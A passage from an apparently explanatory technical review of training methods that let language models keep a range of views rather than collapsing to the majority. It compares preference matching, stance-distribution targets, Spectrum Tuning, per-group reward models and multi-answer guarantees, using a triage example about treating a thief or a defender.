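For the thief scenario, ordinary RLHF at β = 0.1 gives a 98.3/1.7 split between the thief and the defender, or odds of 57.7. The target is 60/40, or odds of 1.5. If λ equals β, then w is one half and the blended odds are the square root of 57.7 × 1.5, which is 9.3, so the model would choose the thief about 90% of the time.

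An ordinary average of the two mixes would have given 79/21, so a geometric blend leaves the minority with a smaller share than a user might expect from "half and half". To give the defender a 35% share, the developer would need to make λ sixteen times as large as β, which puts w at about 0.94.

The new penalty also limits the sharpening when the KL penalty becomes very weak. As β approaches zero, the odds approach the target odds multiplied by exp(Δ/λ), where Δ is the reward gap between the best answers on each side. The thief scenario has a gap of 0.41, so with λ = 1 the model would choose the thief no more than 69% of the time. A gap of 5 would still push the split to 99.6/0.4, so although the target guarantees that a perspective survives, the model may express it too rarely to matter.

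Within each perspective, the answers keep the relative frequencies that RLHF would have given them. A model that recommends the defender 10% of the time would still produce well-argued versions of that recommendation more often than poorly argued ones. The entropy methods don't preserve these frequencies, because they flatten the distribution over good and bad arguments alike.

The practical version works on open-ended answers:

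1. A judge model reads each training question and rates from 0 to 3 how far it involves the chosen value. Only questions rated 2 or 3 count toward the target.
2. The model in training writes eight answers to each question.
3. A second judge places each answer on a scale from 1 to 7 between the two ends of the value, or marks it as malformed.
4. The program keeps a running record of roughly the last 256 ratings.
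5. Each answer's reward increases by λ times log(target share/current share) for its rating. Malformed answers get a fixed penalty.

For example, if λ = 1 and 10% of recent answers favoured the defender against a target of 40%, each new answer for the defender would gain log 4, or 1.39. Each new answer for the thief would lose 0.41.

Because the record pools ratings across questions, a model could meet a 60/40 target by always favouring the thief in six scenarios out of ten and the defender in the other four, without ever varying its answer to any one scenario. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target more natural, because users seldom repeat the same request. But it is poorly suited to someone who samples one scenario many times to see how medics would split, and the theorem about geometric blends does not cover the pooled target.

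The experiments are preliminary. Two runs started from a Llama 3 8B model that had already been through SFT, and each trained it with a reward for one cultural value and a target mix of answers for another. In the first run, the model chose the rewarded side of competitive achievement 43% of the time at the first saved checkpoint and 97% at the end, while its divergence from the target mix on acceptance of hierarchy fell from 0.58 in the starting model to 0.24. The second run rewarded indulgence and set a target mix for individualism. Divergence from that target fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because the model gave fewer neutral answers.

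Many questions about individualism also involve indulgence, so the reward and the target partly conflicted in the second run. The same conflict would often arise in real decisions, since a choice about moral desert may also be a choice about rules. The same judge model supplied the training signal and the final ratings, so some of the improvement could reflect the judge's biases. The reported comparison is with the starting model rather than a run trained on the reward alone, so it is harder to tell how much the target contributed.

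### Training on many draws from one source

Spectrum Tuning, the method of Sorensen and colleagues, leaves out preference training and changes the data. Ordinary SFT usually shows a model one good answer to each request. Spectrum Tuning shows it many answers from the same source, such as one person's replies to a survey, a collection of poems or draws from a random process. The training procedure is simple:

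1. Choose a source and put its examples in random order.
2. Write a description of the source at the start, but leave it out 20% of the time.
3. Add the examples one after another, each with its question if it has one.
4. Train the model to predict each answer from everything before it, without training it to predict the description or the questions.
5. If there is no description, skip the first answer too, because the model has no basis for predicting it.
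6. Go through the data only once.

For a description z and a sequence of questions x and answers y, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(y_j | z, x_1, y_1, …, x_{j−1}, y_{j−1}, x_j)

The first answer trains the model to cover a range. With only a description to go on, the model minimises its average loss by matching each answer's probability to how often that answer occurs. Later answers train it to revise those probabilities as it learns more about the source. If a medic's first three decisions are bold, the model lowers its average loss by giving bold decisions a higher probability, but if it is certain of boldness and the fourth decision is cautious, its loss is large. A single pass through the data matters because a model can memorise draws it sees repeatedly.

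The researchers trained base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 38,800 sequences and tested them on data from separate sources. On the World Values Survey, the trained Gemma predicted a person's next answer correctly 42.6% of the time, about as often as the base model, but its loss fell from 1.50 to 1.36. The improvement is therefore mostly in how much probability the model gives to answers other than the one it rates most likely.

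The other multiple-choice tests mostly followed this pattern. Across five datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning reduced the loss relative to the base model in 14 comparisons out of 15 and tied in the other. It improved accuracy in three, reduced it in two and made no significant difference in ten. In one of the two reductions, on a dataset called flight, Llama's accuracy fell sharply, from 42.0% to 33.4%.

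Sorensen and colleagues tested coverage by asking each model for 100 answers to each of 22 requests that have many valid answers, then counting the distinct valid ones. The table gives the average counts over the three models, along with the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target distributions in the population-match tests described earlier.

| Measure | Base | Post-trained | Spectrum Tuning |
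|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct valid answers, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Distinct valid answers, three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Distinct valid answers, description and examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |
| Divergence from the target distribution | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

Spectrum Tuning helped most when the prompt contained only a description. With these prompts, base models produced valid answers less than 20% of the time, and the post-trained Gemma and Qwen models kept repeating the same answers. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning produced valid answers more than 60% of the time, and about half of those were distinct.

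It did better than the base model on population match in 10 of 21 comparisons, about equally well in 10, and worse in one. It also put more than 90% of its probability on valid answers, compared with about half for the base models.

The method can also restore range after ordinary post-training. When the researchers started from the post-trained models instead of the base models, the average divergence again ended at 0.069, and the number of distinct valid answers from a description alone rose to 33.4. Ordinary post-training had therefore not permanently destroyed the models' ability to match a distribution. This experiment doesn't show whether the retrained models kept their earlier refusals and other safeguards.

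Both the format and the choice of data mattered. With only 3,900 sequences, the divergence was 0.086 for varied data and 0.111 for data about general capabilities, where questions have one right answer. Neither result beat the untuned base models, so the gain in population match required the larger dataset. Training on only the last answer in each sequence raised the divergence to 0.103, because the model had little training in predicting from a description alone.

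Spectrum Tuning does not produce a good general assistant. Models trained with it performed about as well as their base versions on standard capability tests and generally worse than the developers' post-trained versions. When people judged Gemma's answers to chat requests, the Spectrum-Tuned model gave more distinct usable answers than either the base or the post-trained model on one set of open-ended prompts. On another set, it did no better than the base model, and it often ignored requirements such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving one excellent answer may conflict so deeply with covering a range of answers that developers will need a separate model for each.

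### Several models or several rewards

Earlier methods represented groups or users separately rather than combining their preferences into a single compromise. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), cited by Xiao and colleagues, argued that no single reward function can represent a diverse population. Their proposed method, *MaxMin-RLHF*, learns a separate reward model for each cluster of annotators and trains the language model to do as well as possible for the worst-served cluster.

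This protects minorities but ignores their size. Suppose that each cluster in the thief scenario gets a benefit of 1 from its preferred choice and 0 from the other. If the model chooses the thief with probability x, one cluster averages x and the other 1 − x. The lower of the two is highest at x = 50%. The result would be the same if the annotators had split 99/1, so one unusual cluster could get its preferred choice in half of the model's answers.

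*Variational preference learning*, also from 2024, infers a hidden description of each user from a few of that user's comparisons and gives it to the reward model. The reward model can then assign different rewards for two medics who disagree about the thief, without requiring either to belong to a named group. The method needs some past choices from every user, so it addresses few-shot steerability more than the default distribution.

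*Modular pluralism*, from the same year, keeps a general model and adds smaller models trained on text from particular communities. The general model can combine their outputs into one answer that covers several views, follow the one that fits the request, or mix them in chosen proportions. A developer can add a missing community without retraining everything. But someone has to decide which communities get a model, and a community's model can represent its members as narrowly as a general assistant represents the public.

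### Offering several answers

A model might also serve a divided population by giving each user several answers to choose from. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) analyses how well this could work. It compares a model that produces k answers to a prompt with a rival that produces one. The first model wins if a user drawn at random from the population finds any of its answers at least as good as the rival's.

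They proved that a suitable model giving k answers can guarantee a win rate of k/(k + 1) against any rival, and that no method can guarantee more in general. The guarantee is 50% with one answer, 67% with two, 80% with four and 90% with nine.

The proof uses a game with k + 1 players. Each player submits one answer, and the user picks the best. The game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same model and none can gain by switching to another. By symmetry, each player then wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. A rival facing k answers from this model is in the same position as a player who switches, so it can't win more often than that. The k answers together therefore win at least k/(k + 1) of the time.

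Extra answers help only if they differ. A model that always treats the thief first gives 60% of medics their preferred choice, whether it offers one answer or a hundred. If the model instead draws two independent answers from a 60/40 split, 76% of medics find their preferred choice among them, and with four answers, 93% do. Cai and Zheng show that Nash Learning from Human Feedback, which is optimal for a single answer, can collapse to repeating the same answer. When the population is split close to 50/50, its guarantee can stay barely above 50% no matter how many answers it gives.

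For the thief scenario, solving the game with k answers, where k is at least two, gives odds of 1.5^(1/k) for the thief, or 55/45 with two answers and 53/47 with four. These are the square root and fourth root of the original odds of 1.5, whereas preference training at β = 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power. Because another copy of the majority's answer adds little to the set, the resulting model gives the minority more than its share of the population. The model would therefore be a poor source for estimating how medics split.

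Independent draws are also wasteful, because a model that deliberately offered one plan for each patient would satisfy every medic in this example with two answers. Cai and Zheng reject training on whole sets of answers because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with k and the model could no longer generate the answers in parallel. For a simple decision, asking for several different plans in one prompt, as in the previous section, may be an adequate substitute, though it lacks the guarantee.

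No one has yet tested the guarantee on real language models. Cai and Zheng describe ways to train the model by having it play against copies of itself, but one requires storing a series of past models, and others are guaranteed to converge only in the limit. Cai and Zheng also assume that the user can identify the best answer. In an emergency, a medic might compare two plans but wouldn't read nine, and an automatic selector would make mistakes.

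The guarantee also weakens when a model shows fewer answers than it was trained to give. A model trained to give nine answers has a guaranteed win rate of 90% when it shows all nine, but 30% when it shows three and 10% when it shows one. A model trained to give one answer has a guaranteed win rate of 50%, so a developer needs to know in advance how many answers users will look at.

### Who chooses the mix

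Under each method, someone decides how often a view appears. In preference matching, the annotators do, and they may not resemble the people the system serves. In stance-distribution matching, the developer chooses the target. Dierking and colleagues' two experiments used invented targets with no neutral answers, one of which put a quarter of the answers at each extreme. These targets were reasonable for testing control over the mix, but they don't represent any real population. For triage, the target might come from medics, the hospital's patients or the wider public, and a formula can't determine which of them should count.

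The choice of training method also affects safety. Suppose that 2% of annotators would rank patients by religion. Ordinary preference training at β = 0.1 raises their odds of 2 to 98 to the tenth power, so the model would practically never rank patients that way. A model trained with preference matching would do so in one of every 50 answers. Sharpening therefore acts as a safeguard, and a method that removes it needs another one. With an explicit target, a developer can give one perspective almost no weight without shrinking the others in the same way.

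Spectrum Tuning depends on who supplied its data, and the data it needs is hardest to get for decision styles. It needs many answers from the same person or process, but most preference datasets contain unconnected judgments. Stance-distribution matching needs no human answers once someone has chosen the target distribution, but it needs a judge that can recognise each style. The model wrote about 74,000 answers during training in each of the two runs.

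A wide default is not always desirable, even when it has the right mix of decision styles. A triage assistant that uses one style 60% of the time and another 40% could treat two identical pairs of patients differently by chance. That variation would be useful for simulating a population, but hard to justify to the patient who lost out. For an assistant that acts for one medic, a predictable default would be better, along with the ability to adopt other styles well when instructed.

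Widening a model's default range can make it less steerable by instruction, because preference matching applies to every prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for high moral desert and 80% of annotators prefer the answer that follows the request. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, ordinary preference training at β = 0.1 would make the model follow the request more than 99.99% of the time, while preference matching would make it do so only 80% of the time. To avoid this, a developer could use the range-preserving objective only for contested prompts that name no perspective, and ordinary preference training for the rest. The judge that selects questions for stance-distribution matching could apply this rule.

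The experiments don't yet show that a wider default improves instructed steerability. Slocum and colleagues measured variety, and Dierking and colleagues leave open whether stance-distribution matching preserves steerability. Spectrum Tuning improved few-shot steerability by making models less overconfident, but its tests did not include following one principle and then its opposite. The recognition training described earlier restored instructed steerability most clearly, but left the narrow default mostly in place. Dierking's group suggest combining that training with a target mix, which would treat the default and the ability to depart from it as separate goals.
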